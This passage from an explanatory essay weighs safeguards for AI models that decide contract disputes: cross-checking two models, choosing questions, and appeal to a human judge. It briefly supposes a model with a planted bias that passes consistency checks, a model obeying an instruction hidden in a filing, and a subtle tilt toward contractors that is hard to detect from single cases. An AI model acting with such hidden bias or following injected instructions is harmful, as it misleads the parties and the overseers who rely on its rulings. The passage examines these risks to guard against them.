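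In an example from the paper, two models review 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those, they also accept the true claim, so the check exposes the error. In the other four, they confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks just like a correct answer. A model with a planted bias would probably be consistent in this way, so the check is better at catching careless errors than deliberate bias.

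Somebody must also choose the questions. If the pump maker never asks about maintenance reports, accurate answers to everything else won't help the bottler. And some decisions, such as who bears the cost of late steel under a vague contract, can't be broken down into factual questions.

### Appeal to a person

Appeal to a human is the most familiar remedy, and it suits mistakes that the losing side can see. If the model overlooked a letter or followed an instruction hidden in a filing, a person can read the papers and decide the case again. Either side can also appeal to a person when two models disagree.

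A person who hears an appeal from the model's decision won't always decide better. In *Judge AI* (2026), as in Posner and Saran's experiment with GPT-5, a language model followed the law more accurately than human judges had in the same cases. A company with the law on its side might therefore prefer the model's decision to an appeal. But the model reasoned much like a group of students who applied the rules strictly, and few people would want those students as judges. Whether an appeal improves or worsens the model's decision depends partly on how free judges should be to depart from a strict reading of the law.

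An appeal is much less useful when the loser can't see the fault. The bottler can't appeal over an email it doesn't know exists. A slight tilt is also hard to prove from one decision. Suppose a model should favour each side in half of close cases but favours contractors in 60% of them. Each decision might look reasonable to the person hearing the appeal. The bottler has only its own case, but it would need about 200 close cases for a four-in-five chance of detecting the tilt.
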